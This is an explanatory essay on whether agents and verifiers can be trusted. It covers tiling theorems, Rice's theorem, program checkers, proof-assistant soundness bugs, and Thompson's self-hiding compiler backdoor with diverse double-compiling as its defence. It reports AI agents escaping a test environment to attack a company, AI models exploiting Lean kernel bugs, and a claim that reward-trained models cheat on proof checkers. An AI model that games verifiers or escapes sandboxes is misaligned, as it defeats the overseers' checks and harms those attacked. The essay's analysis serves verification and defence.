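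Paradoxes can still arise if the reasoner knows its own probabilities exactly. Let L be a sentence that is true exactly when the reasoner gives it a probability below 1. If the reasoner gave L a probability below 1 and knew it, it would be certain that L was true, so the probability would be 1. If it gave L a probability of 1 and knew it, it would be certain that L was false.

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way to avoid the contradiction, which MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) described as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem on truth. Their reasoner knows its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly. It gives L a probability of 1 and is certain that this probability is above 0.999, above 0.999999, and so on for any number of nines. But it is also certain, wrongly, that the probability is slightly below 1.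 The error is too small for the contradiction to follow. The proof shows that such an assignment of probabilities exists but gives no way to compute one.

Probabilities alone do not prevent procrastination. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* considers agents that consult a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that gives probabilities for what programs will do, even programs that consult the device itself. Each agent presses the button if there is any doubt that a later one will. Any doubt would lead some agent to press it, which would remove the doubt, so the oracle's only consistent answer is that the button will certainly be pressed. Given that answer, no agent has a reason to press it, and it is consistent that none ever does. The post adds that Christiano's probabilistic logic has the same problem.

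*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) goes further, giving a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and revising them over time. The method treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. It must set prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices repeatedly failed to reflect a pattern that a fast program could detect, the program could make unlimited profits from it, so in the long run the prices must reflect such patterns.

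A reasoner that meets this requirement, called a logical inductor, comes to trust its future beliefs. If it supposes that it will later give a statement a probability above 0.95, then under that supposition it gives the statement a probability of roughly 0.95 or more, even if it now thinks the statement unlikely. This is a probabilistic version of "if I come to believe it, it is probably true".

The reasoner's trust in its future beliefs has to be slightly imprecise. A statement could be true exactly when the reasoner's probability for it on some future day is below 0.5. If that probability will be exactly 0.5, the statement is false, so a reasoner supposing this should now give the statement a very low probability. The theorem allows for this, and when the reasoner supposes only that the future probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it gives the statement a probability of roughly 0.5.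 *Logical Induction* and Christiano's logic thus share the idea of imprecise self-knowledge. A shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), describes it as limited-precision access to future beliefs.

These guarantees apply in the long run. They don't establish how many days the reasoner needs before anyone should rely on its beliefs, and Demski and colleagues note that its early beliefs can be almost anything. As with Willard's theories, an outsider's reason for confidence is a proof in ordinary mathematics, in this case the theorem about traders.

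*Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that self-trust may also be possible for heuristic estimators, hypothetical programs that revise numerical estimates in response to arguments short of proof. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to them, but the paper says the idea is hard to investigate until it is clearer how such estimators would work.

### What a tiling theorem guarantees

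*Understanding Trust* gives theorems for agents that maximise expected utility, meaning that they choose the option whose possible results have the highest probability-weighted average value. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other agent when given the chance. The agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Under this theory, an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in.

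The simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses a complete plan at the start, with an action for every situation. The theorem assumes that a plan's results depend only on the agent's outward behaviour. Then for any plan that involves self-modification, another plan produces the same behaviour without it and does equally well, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because the agent has settled everything in advance and never has to trust a later decision.

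Their main theorem doesn't assume that the agent plans in advance. The agent makes each decision when it comes up, and knows only that its other decisions will follow the same rule. It still never strictly prefers to modify itself, but the theorem needs stronger assumptions, some of which rule out cases where the agent fails to coordinate with itself.

Such failures can happen. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button, then forgets its choice and chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other choice to be red, it does better by pressing red, and so can end up with $5 instead of $10.

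Another assumption, "Faith in Joint Argmax", requires the agent to estimate the value of its best future choice accurately without knowing what that choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They also assume that each self-modification changes only one decision. They call their results sketches and say that tiling theorems have a long way to go before they can offer much practical advice. An unsigned follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims to weaken the accuracy requirement by allowing an error whose running average shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

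Even with realistic assumptions, a tiling theorem would show only that an agent keeps its properties. The main theorem does not depend on whether the agent's goals are good, so an agent that wanted to flood the town would be just as willing to leave itself unmodified.

### Does anyone need proof?

One objection to the successor problem is that no sensible agent demands proof before it trusts; people hire surgeons and board aeroplanes without it. Bill Hibbard argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that proof would be worth little here anyway. An agent that proves things about its environment must first assume how likely various environments are and how reliable its own memory is. Because these assumptions are arbitrary, he argues, its proofs are no more reliable than a statistical calculation.

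Demski, who has worked on both approaches, seems largely to agree. He wrote in the discussion thread *seeking collaborators* that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results looked strong enough and their solutions looked less suspicious.

The best reply to the objection is that small risks accumulate over a long chain of changes. If each change to a program has an independent 99.9% chance of being safe, a thousand changes have only about a 37% chance of all being safe. For a 99% chance that a million changes are all safe, the risk of each could be only about one in a hundred million. Ordinary judgment seems unlikely to be that reliable.

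Proof would help with part of this risk. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that T misdescribes the river. If T describes it correctly, the conclusions of a million valid proofs in T are all true, so the total risk stays at one in a thousand instead of growing with each change. But no number of proofs in T can reduce that risk, and Hibbard's argument applies to it in full.

So the objection shows that an agent doesn't always need proof to trust its successor, though proof is still valuable for a long series of changes. Without proof, the agent needs some other evidence about its successor, and an outsider who doubts the agent can't rely on the agent's own estimate.

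Engineers who build self-modifying agents today generally rely on tests. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes agents whose changes must pass gates, which are checks that accept or reject a change. According to the paper, gates can only select among behaviours that the underlying AI model already produces. If the model fails at random, a gate can select the successes, but if it fails the same way every time, there are no successes to select. The paper's remedy is to use the program that verifies the finished task to guide the agent while it works. The result then depends on how much that verifier can detect.

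## What a checker can and cannot check

A gate for self-modifying agents is a program that judges other programs. The mathematical limits on such programs are older than the electronic computer.

### The halting problem

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose there were such a program, H. Given the code of a program p and an input x, H always answers "stops" or "runs forever", and is always right. One could then write a program D that takes the code of any program p and does the following:

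1. It uses H to find out whether p stops when its input is p's own code.
2. If H answers "stops", D loops forever.
3. If H answers "runs forever", D stops.

When D is run on its own code, it loops forever if H outputs that D stops, and it stops if H outputs that D runs forever. H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result from stopping to nearly all other program behaviour. Under Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property. A property is behavioural if it depends only on what a program outputs for each input, not on how its code is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. Having fewer than a hundred lines is a property of the code, and a program can easily check it.

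The proof shows that any such algorithm could be used to solve the halting problem. Suppose the property is "sometimes orders the dam's gate to open", and let q be a program that has it. To find out whether a program p stops on input x, we can write a program M that runs p on x, ignores the result, and then behaves exactly like q. If p stops, M sometimes orders the gate to open. If p runs forever, M never reaches q and never orders anything. An algorithm that decides whether M has the property therefore also decides whether p stops on x.

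The argument assumes only that a program that loops forever on every input lacks the property. If such a program has the property, the same argument works for the property's negation.

### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems are about algorithms that must answer correctly for every program, so they don't rule out proofs about a particular one. For example, a program that records the water level once and stops will never open a gate, and its few lines of code are enough to prove it.

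A checker that may also answer "don't know" can be sound, but it will fail to pass infinitely many safe programs. If it failed to pass only finitely many, adding a list of them to the checker would let it decide the property, which is impossible.

This limitation matters less to someone who is still writing the program, because many programs do the same job and she can choose one whose safety she can prove. In the 1990s the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee developed this idea as proof-carrying code. The supplier of a program attaches a proof that it is safe, which may take great ingenuity to find, and the recipient verifies the proof mechanically with a small checker.

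*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains how showing that a program is safe differs from showing that it is dangerous. An exploit is an input that makes a program do something forbidden, and anyone can confirm it by running the program on that input. "This program has an exploit" is therefore a Σ₁ statement, meaning that some finite object passes a mechanical check. "This program has no exploit" is a Π₁ statement, which covers every possible input, so no list of passed tests can establish it. Kang and Kim prove that a cleverer search does not remove this limit. If an AI system proposes exploits and stops after a number of attempts it can compute beforehand, it will find nothing in infinitely many programs that do have exploits.

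They apply this to an incident in July 2026, when agents built on an OpenAI model escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents chained together vulnerabilities nobody knew about. Undecidability doesn't seem necessary to explain this. OpenAI had one particular environment to secure, and tests can miss flaws even in a program simple enough to verify completely.

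### A weak checker and a strong worker

Often an outsider needs to know only whether a program's latest answer is right, not whether the program is always right. In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan, computer scientists at Berkeley, defined program checkers for this purpose. A checker for a task receives a program P and an input x. It may toss coins, and it may run P on x and on other inputs. It has to meet two conditions:

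- If P is correct on every input, the checker almost certainly accepts.
- If P's answer on x is wrong, the checker almost certainly rejects.

If P is right about x but wrong elsewhere, the checker may accept or reject P's answer. Blum and Kannan also wanted the checker to be faster than any program that does the task itself. This rule excludes a second copy of P, which would repeat P's errors. It gives a partial answer to what "independent" should mean for a check like Roxanne's dipstick.

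The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds had published a good example in 1977. Someone claims that C is the product of two matrices A and B, which are square tables of numbers with n rows and n columns. The school method of multiplying them takes n³ multiplications. Freivalds' test takes about 3n² for each round:

1. Toss a coin for each entry of a list r of n numbers, and write 0 or 1.
2. Multiply B by r, and then A by the result.
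3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept if the two final lists are the same.

A correct C always passes. If C is wrong, the difference AB − C has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. The test misses the error only if multiplying this difference by r gives zero in every row. Suppose the coin for the jth entry of r is tossed last. The other entries contribute a fixed amount s to row i, so the total for that row is s if the last coin gives 0 and s + d if it gives 1. These totals cannot both be zero, so at least one result of the last toss exposes the error. Each round therefore misses the error with probability at most 1/2.

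For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a faulty worker reports 51 instead of 50. Of the four possible lists r, (0, 1) and (1, 1) expose the error. With (0, 1), the correct product gives (22, 50) and the faulty one gives (22, 51). The lists (0, 0) and (1, 0) miss the error because they multiply the faulty column by zero.

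The chance that twenty rounds with fresh coin flips all miss an error is at most 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. For matrices with a thousand rows, the twenty rounds take at most about 60 million multiplications, while the school method takes a billion. Someone who starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the product is right, as with the auditor, ends with odds of more than nine million to one if every round passes.

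The worker must not know the coins in advance, or it could choose a wrong C that gives the right result for that particular r. The test also depends on the algebra, which ensures that even one wrong entry changes the result for at least half of all possible lists. A program that misbehaves on one input in a trillion may have no such structure, and random tests would almost certainly miss the fault.

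Interactive proofs extend the method to much harder claims. A checker with limited time, who can flip coins to choose questions at random, questions a prover that has unlimited computing power but may lie. An honest prover can convince the checker of any true claim of the right kind, while no prover has more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, identified the claims that a checker can verify in this way. They are exactly those that a computer could settle with unlimited time and memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the claim's length, a result written as IP = PSPACE. One such claim is that the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board far too large to search. The main technique is to restate the claim as an equation between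 polynomials and test it at random points, since two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few. The halting problem, which Turing proved no computer can solve, is not in PSPACE, so even an all-powerful prover cannot enable the checker to settle it in general.

### Proof assistants that verify their own checkers

A proof assistant is a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks them. In most proof assistants, only a small part, the kernel, decides what counts as proved, so a mistake elsewhere should not let a false theorem through. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) states that one can trust a proof verified in the proof assistant Lean if the kernel is correct. The kernel is a trust anchor, and several groups have used proof assistants to verify kernels. Because of Gödel's second theorem, these groups had to weaken the logic they verified or make an extra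 assumption.

In 2006, John Harrison used HOL Light, whose kernel has about 400 lines of code, to prove two results about its own logic. He first proved that the logic is consistent if the axiom that an infinite set exists is removed. He then proved that the full logic is consistent by adding an axiom that provides a much larger infinite set than HOL Light otherwise needs. His proofs covered a mathematical model of the kernel that left out its rules for adding definitions. They did not cover the actual code, the compiler or the hardware.

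In 2022, Oskar Abrahamsson and colleagues presented Candle, a copy of HOL Light that closes most of these gaps. They proved that every theorem it exports is valid, and their proof covers the machine code that the processor runs. The proof assumes that a large enough universe of sets exists. They carried it out in another proof assistant, HOL4, so it also relies on HOL4's kernel, which it does not cover. The proof's model of the processor could also be wrong.

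Jared Davis's theorem prover Milawa, from 2009, can replace its own checker with a faster one. The original checker must first accept a proof that any statement the new one accepts has a proof the original would accept. Davis built a series of increasingly powerful checkers this way. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because he had to prove only that such proofs exist, not that the statements they prove are true. Davis and Magnus Myreen later used HOL4 to prove Milawa sound down to its machine code. They needed no new axiom, because HOL4's logic is stronger than Milawa's, but they still had to trust HOL4 and a model of the processor.

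Lean4Lean, which Mario Carneiro described in 2024, is a version of Lean's kernel written in Lean. It can check all of Lean's main mathematical library, but Carneiro presented the proof of its correctness as unfinished. He had earlier shown on paper that an older version of Lean's logic is consistent, assuming ordinary set theory and some infinite sets so large that the theory cannot prove they exist.

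None of this would persuade someone who distrusted every proof assistant, since an unsound HOL4 could also prove Candle sound. Verification is more useful against accidental mistakes in thousands of lines of code, because such mistakes are unlikely to cancel out exactly.

### False proofs that passed

A soundness bug in a kernel lets it accept a proof of False, a statement that is never true and implies every other statement. An earlier fault in Lean bypassed the kernel. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), Lean versions before 4.20.0 (released in 2025) could report success for a theorem that had not passed the kernel's ordinary check.

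In the summer of 2026, people using AI systems found a series of bugs in Lean's kernel. Patrick Hulin found one in July with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026). The danger was limited because only a malicious program running alongside the kernel could exploit the bug, and such programs could already cheat in cruder ways.

The next bug was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Openwall (2026), which runs a security mailing list, reported that both Lean's kernel and Nanoda, an independent checker, accepted the proof. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced it to a bug in the kernel. The notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explain that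 Nanoda did not have this bug, but Kumar's proof also exploited a different bug in Nanoda. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, commented that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

In August Lean's developers fixed three more routes to a proof of False, all of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models. *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes them:

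- The kernel remembered which expressions it had found equal and inferred further equalities from them. Its test was too incomplete to justify this, so the answer to one question could depend on which questions came before it. Nanoda caught both exploits of this bug.
- A function that decides whether an expression is a proposition gave the wrong answer for some malformed expressions. Nanoda accepted the resulting false proof as well, though the developers believe that Lean4Lean does not have the bug.
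- Lean counts how many references there are to each object in memory. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make this counter overflow and corrupt the object.

The third fault was in the runtime, the software that manages memory while Lean programs run. A proof that Lean4Lean follows Lean's logic would not rule out such a fault, because Lean4Lean is a Lean program and uses the same runtime.

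Lean can also use the results of compiled code in a proof, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* warns that this extends trust from the kernel to the whole compiler. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated a nonsensical proof that Lean accepted because of a fault in a function that cuts up text, not in the kernel.

A soundness bug in Rocq, another proof assistant, came to light in August. Rocq is meant to reject recursive definitions that might run forever, so it normally accepts one only if some argument gets smaller at each step. Red Hat (2026) described a flaw that let it accept two functions that call each other without the argument shrinking. This made it possible to define a number equal to its own successor, and so to prove False. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72703* traces the flaw to Coq 8.20, released before Coq was renamed Rocq. Machine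 Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too.

These bugs give little reason to doubt ordinary mathematics in Lean. *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) notes that each of Selsam's three bugs needs a deliberately constructed input, and matters only when someone checks proofs from an untrusted source. But an AI system that gets a reward for every proof the kernel accepts is an untrusted source. One of the bettors in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a wager between formal-methods researchers, argues that this kind of training consistently produces models that cheat, and that it will do so in Lean too.

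### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Two recent papers use the classical theorems to argue that AI systems face similar limits. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, argue that no system can have all three of the properties in their title. They define them as follows:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a false answer, though it may answer "don't know".
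- A group of people trusts a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system reasons at human level if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

Let A be a system that judges whether programs always stop. The simplest version of the proof assumes that A always gives an answer, and builds a program that uses A to check whether the program itself always stops. If A answers yes, the program loops forever, and otherwise it stops. An accurate A cannot answer yes, because that answer would be false, so the program stops. People who trust A can conclude from this that the program stops, but A cannot give that answer.

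The proof is valid, but the people have an advantage over A only because they assume that A is accurate. Without that assumption, they can show only that the program stops if A is accurate, and nothing prevents A from showing the same. Gödel's proof has the same form, with Con(T) as the assumption and G as the conclusion.

A weaker definition of trust removes the conflict. Suppose people are 99% confident that A is accurate. They can then be only about 99% confident that the program stops, which falls short of a proof. Relaxing accuracy doesn't help in the same way. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that give probabilities, where each probability need only be within 0.25 of the true one. They prove that for any such system that always finishes, some program provably stops with probability at least 0.99, but the system always abstains on it.

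If human-level reasoning means matching people on the problems they usually face, the theorem no longer applies. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that an accurate and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Its designers could give it the answer for this program, but that would produce a new system, A′, and another program could do the opposite of what A′ predicts. Adding a second trusted system doesn't help either, since a program can consult both and loop forever if either answers yes.

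### Is alignment unverifiable?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) draws a broader conclusion in the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, which defines an alignment property as any non-trivial behavioural property. By Rice's theorem, there is no universal verifier for such a property, meaning no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

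Considering only finite machines does not fully avoid the problem. Gumbau Mezquita grants that an exhaustive search could settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, although it might take impossibly long. But no algorithm can settle such questions for all finite systems at once, a result that goes back to the Soviet mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot in 1950. That result does not apply to the usual engineering problem of proving one property of one system.

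He also considers systems that modify themselves. He proves that, under mild conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next modification will preserve its safety. This is another instance of Rice's theorem. He goes further and concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour eventually stops changing, which he takes to mean that the system is no longer general.

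That does not follow. Suppose that a program is safe if it always gives an answer and never outputs 13, and that each modification adds 1 to everything the program outputs. This rule meets the conditions of his theorem because it makes some safe programs unsafe, such as one that always outputs 12. But a program that always outputs 14 will go on to output 15, 16 and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, yet every later version is provably safe because the output only increases. This program isn't a general AI system, but it shows that endless change alone does not rule out a proof. One would need a further argument that generality does.

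Gumbau Mezquita also rejects supervision by other AI systems. He argues that a supervisor able to verify everything a general AI system might do would have to be just as general, and would then need a supervisor itself. But a supervisor may need to check only each answer or action before it takes effect, and Freivalds' test shows that a checker can sometimes do this with far less computing power than the worker. To argue against weaker supervisors, he constructs a system that behaves well on every input the checker examines and badly on all the others. The construction requires knowing in advance which inputs the checker will examine, just as a cheating worker would need to know the random coin flips in Freivalds' test. His worry is still reasonable for actions whose consequences nobody can check in time.

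### Programs built together with their proofs

Some researchers accept Rice's theorem and propose building AI systems that don't depend on a universal verifier. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that powerful AI should run only with machine-checkable proofs that it meets human requirements. In 2025 Gabriel Melo and colleagues proposed assembling AI systems from a finite set of operations already proved aligned, and requiring that the systems always halt. Their proposal needs a guarantee only for systems built this way, so it can succeed even if, as Gumbau Mezquita objects, the guarantee does not extend to all finite systems.

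Self-modification can follow the same rule. Suppose a gate that the agent cannot alter accepts a new version only with a proof that the version will never open the dam at high water. If the first version is safe and the gate's proof checker is sound, every later version is safe too. The engineers can prove this by induction, without predicting what those versions will be.

The gate will also reject some safe changes, because their proofs are too long or nobody can find them. Gumbau Mezquita rightly counts this as a loss of capability. The loss may be large for today's AI systems, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training. It is also hard to write down what "safe" should mean for most of what these systems do, and *The Equational Theories Project* points out that Lean offers no protection if a person or an AI tool writes the wrong statement to be proved. Proofs seem more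 practical for a small controller that limits what the AI system can do, such as one that ignores every request to open a river gate when the water is high.

Even a correct proof about such a controller usually applies to its source code, but the processor runs the machine code that a compiler produces from that source.

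## A compiler that hides its own corruption

A compiler is a program that translates source code, the text that programmers write, into machine code, the numbers that a processor executes. A file of machine code is called a binary. Most people who inspect software read its source, so they rely on the compiler to translate it faithfully.

A compiler is a program too, and programmers often write it in the language it translates. A C compiler, for example, is usually written in C. Its source code cannot run until another program, normally an earlier binary of the same compiler, has turned it into machine code. Each binary therefore descends from an older one, back to a first compiler that somebody wrote in another language or directly in machine code. Programmers call this process bootstrapping.

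### Thompson's three stages

Ken Thompson, who created the operating system Unix with Dennis Ritchie, showed how to hide an attack in this line of descent. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), the printed version of his Turing Award lecture, builds up the attack in three stages.

The first stage is a program that prints its own source code. This looks impossible, because a program that simply quoted its whole text would have to quote the quotation as well. The trick is to use one piece of text twice, as this English sentence does:

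Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the whole line again. Thompson's program stores most of its text as a list of character codes, which it prints first as numbers and then as text. Gödel's sentence G refers to itself in much the same way. Thompson pointed out that such a program can carry and reproduce any amount of extra material.

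The second stage shows how a binary can contain information that is no longer in its source. C programmers write `\n` for the character that starts a new line. The compiler's source handled this with a rule that amounted to "if you read `\n`, output `\n`", which doesn't give the character's number. The older binary that compiled this rule filled in the number.

Suppose we want to add `\v` for the vertical tab, whose character code is 11. The old binary rejects `\v`, so we can't yet write "if you read `\v`, output `\v`". We write "output 11" instead, compile the compiler, and install the new binary. Then we change the source to "output `\v`", which the new binary compiles correctly. The number 11 no longer appears in the source, but every later binary will contain it.

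In the third stage, Thompson added code that made the compiler look for the source of `login`, the Unix program that checks passwords. When it found this source, it produced a `login` that also accepted a password Thompson knew, which let him log in as any user. Anyone who read the compiler's source would soon have noticed the addition, so Thompson added a second piece of code. This looked for the source of the compiler itself and used the self-reproducing trick to insert both pieces into the new binary. He compiled this version once, installed the binary as the official compiler, and deleted both additions from the source.

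After that, the source of both programs was clean. But anyone who compiled the clean compiler source with the installed binary got another corrupt compiler, which would put the back door into `login` again.

### The Air Force study and Thompson's real attack

Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force critique of the operating system Multics. He could not find the reference, so he cited an "Unknown Air Force Document". It was a 1974 study by Paul Karger and Roger Schell, and Wheeler (2009) quotes the passage on this attack in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. Karger and Schell wrote that an intruder could put a trap door in the Multics compiler for the language PL/I, and that it could survive recompilation because the compiler was itself written in PL/I. They considered it more complex than other trap doors but "quite practical to implement".

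Russ Cox's *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) reports that the same study suggested buyers should require source code so they could inspect a system on delivery, and that it raised the compiler attack as a possible obstacle to this inspection.

Thompson's lecture left some readers unsure whether he had carried out the attack. Garcia had always wondered if it was just a thought experiment (*trusting trust code*, a 2023 message to a mailing list on Unix history). In September 2023 Cox, a programmer, emailed Thompson to ask for the code. Thompson replied that Cox was the first person to ask, and sent him a file called `nih.a` ("not invented here"). Cox published the code with annotations. He also wrote an emulator of an early version of Unix to run it on, according to *trusting trust*, a set of online notes.

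Thompson had used the attack on another group at Bell Labs. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* quotes his 2021 account, which contradicts the usual story that the victims never noticed anything. The corrupt compiler had a bug that made it one byte longer each time it compiled itself. The group noticed the growth, investigated, and eventually rebuilt the compiler from assembly code, a readable form of machine code. This removed the attack, though Thompson was not sure they ever realised what it was. The code that Cox published doesn't have the bug, and Wheeler warns against assuming that future attackers will make such mistakes.

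### Why inspection from inside fails

Suppose a company has a compiler's binary and its source, and that this binary or its ancestors built every other tool on the company's computers. The company wants to know whether the binary is clean or corrupt. It can try several checks:

- It can read the source, which is the same in both cases.
- It can compile the source again and compare the result with the installed binary. A clean binary reproduces itself, but so does a corrupt one.
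- It can test `login`. The program works normally unless a tester happens to type the secret password.
- It can examine the binary with a disassembler, a program that turns machine code back into readable instructions. But the compiler built the disassembler too, and may have made it leave out the incriminating ones. Wheeler writes that Thompson's attack did this.

Each check gives the same result whether the binary is clean or corrupt, so its likelihood ratio is 1, like that of the auditor's "yes". This happens because the tools that read and build the source are part of the system under suspicion.

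This argument assumes that the attacker anticipated every tool the company would use, which no attacker can do perfectly. By Rice's theorem, no program can recognise every compiler or disassembler by its behaviour. The corrupted compiler must instead look for particular patterns in the source, and a rewrite done for other reasons may remove them. Wheeler calls this weakness fragility but doesn't think defenders should rely on it. An attacker can make the compiler look for many patterns, so that some still match when others fail, and programmers may mistake a failure for an ordinary bug.

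Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." That goes further than his demonstration, which rules out only evidence from inside the system. Still, many people thought there was no defence against the attack. Schneier (2006) wrote in *Countering "Trusting Trust"* that everyone knew there was none, then introduced a paper that offered one.

### Diverse double-compiling

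Compiling the source with a second, unrelated compiler and comparing the two binaries doesn't reveal the corruption, because even two honest compilers turn the same source into different machine code. No algorithm can decide in general whether two different binaries behave alike.

In a short online post in 1998, the programmer Henry Spencer suggested getting around this by running the second compiler's binary and comparing its output. David A. Wheeler developed the idea in a 2005 paper and his 2009 dissertation, and named it diverse double-compiling.

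Let A be the suspect binary, S its published source and T the second compiler. In the simplest case, A is supposed to come from compiling S with an earlier compiler that was itself built from S. The procedure is then as follows:

1. Compile S with A, and check that the result is identical to A. If it isn't, something in the build is not under control, and the later steps will fail too.
2. Compile S with T to get a new compiler, B.
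3. Compile S with B to get another compiler, C.
4. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

B's machine code will differ from A's because a different compiler produced it. But if T translated S correctly and A is clean, both A and B do what S specifies, so they must give the same output when they compile the same source. Compiling S with A produces A itself, as the first step confirmed, and compiling S with B produces C, so C must then be identical to A.

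If A is corrupt, it contains instructions that do not come from S. A was not used to produce B or C, so C should not contain those instructions, and the comparison fails.

If the compiler that produced A was built from source other than S, the second step uses that source instead. The 2005 paper did not cover this case.

The method depends on several assumptions. T must translate the source correctly. The compiler that the source describes must always give the same output for the same input, without depending on, for example, the clock or a random number. The testers also need genuine copies of A and S, and the computer and the comparison program must not falsify the result.

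Wheeler expressed these assumptions in formal logic and used an automated theorem prover, prover9, to derive the conclusions. The first theorem, which needs five assumptions, is that if C and A are identical, then A corresponds exactly to S. The second, which needs nine, is that a clean compiler will always pass. A failed comparison therefore means that at least one of the nine assumptions is false, but the cause may not be an attack.

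### The second compiler need not be clean

The method does more than move the problem to another compiler. The proof makes T a trust anchor, but T has to compile only one program correctly, the source it is given in the second step. It can have bugs and even back doors, as long as they don't affect the result of that compilation. If T inserted a back door of its own, C would most likely differ from A, and the testers would have a reason to investigate. If A is corrupt, it can pass only if T, or the computer T runs on, introduces exactly the same corruption.

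Suppose that a clean compiler A always passes the test, and that a corrupt A has a 1 in 100 chance of being tested against a T with the same corruption. If the odds that A is clean were 9 to 1 before the test, a match raises them to 900 to 1, a probability of about 0.999. A further test with a third compiler could raise the odds again, but not if that compiler is likely to share any corruption in T.

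The defender also has an unusual advantage in computer security, because she can choose T after the attack and the attacker doesn't know which compiler she will choose. T can be slow, since she needs it for only one job, and she can write it herself and keep it secret. An old compiler is a good choice if it predates A, because its authors could hardly have made it recognise a program that did not exist yet.

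If she gave up A and used T for everything, she would depend entirely on T, whereas an attacker has to corrupt both A and T to pass the comparison.

### Three tests

Wheeler first tried the method on tcc, a small C compiler, using the much larger compiler GCC as T. The comparison failed, although there was no attack. One cause was a bug in how tcc converted certain small numbers, which made a tcc compiled with itself generate longer instructions than a tcc compiled with GCC. The other was that tcc stored some numbers in 12 bytes but set only 10 of them, so theRemaining two bytes varied. After Wheeler changed the source to avoid both problems, the binaries matched.

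Wheeler's second test was the only one with a compiler known to be corrupt. The computer scientist Wolfgang Goerigk had written a clean and a corrupt version of a small Lisp compiler. Both could reproduce themselves from the clean source, so recompilation alone did not expose the corrupt one. Wheeler used another Lisp system as T. The result matched the clean binary but not the corrupt one, and the differences showed code that looked for a login program.

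The third test showed that the method worked on a large compiler. Wheeler wanted to check the GCC binary that came with Fedora, a version of Linux, but Fedora had not recorded enough information to rebuild it exactly. He therefore built his own binary of GCC 3.0.4 and used Intel's compiler as T. This comparison also failed at first. After a long search, he found that GCC's build process reused part of a library from an earlier stage, although it was documented as rebuilding everything. Once he corrected this, the binaries were identical.

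So in both tests on C compilers, the first comparison raised a false alarm. A mismatch is fairly weak evidence of an attack until somebody traces its cause, which can take a long time in a program as large as GCC. A match is much stronger evidence that the compiler is clean, because a corrupt one would pass only in unusual circumstances.

A match does not show that the source is harmless, so people still have to read it. Reading only the latest version may not be enough, because an attacker could put malicious code in the source for one release and remove it before the next. The next release's source would be clean, but its binary would still be corrupt if the developers compiled it with the earlier, corrupt one. Wheeler calls this a pop-up attack and recommends testing every release before anyone uses it to compile other software.

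### Reproducible builds

Diverse double-compiling needs a reproducible build, one that gives exactly the same binary whenever someone repeats it with the same source and tools. Many builds are not reproducible, often because the binary includes the time of compilation or the build handles files in a varying order. The Debian project, which produces another version of Linux, aims to make all its packages reproducible, and Wheeler reports a lot of progress.

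Reproducible builds let outsiders compile a program from its published source and check that the result matches the binary its supplier distributes. They could reveal attacks such as the one on the software company SolarWinds, where malware inserted a back door during the build. They do not catch Thompson's attack by themselves, because everyone who uses the same corrupt compiler will get the same corrupt binary.

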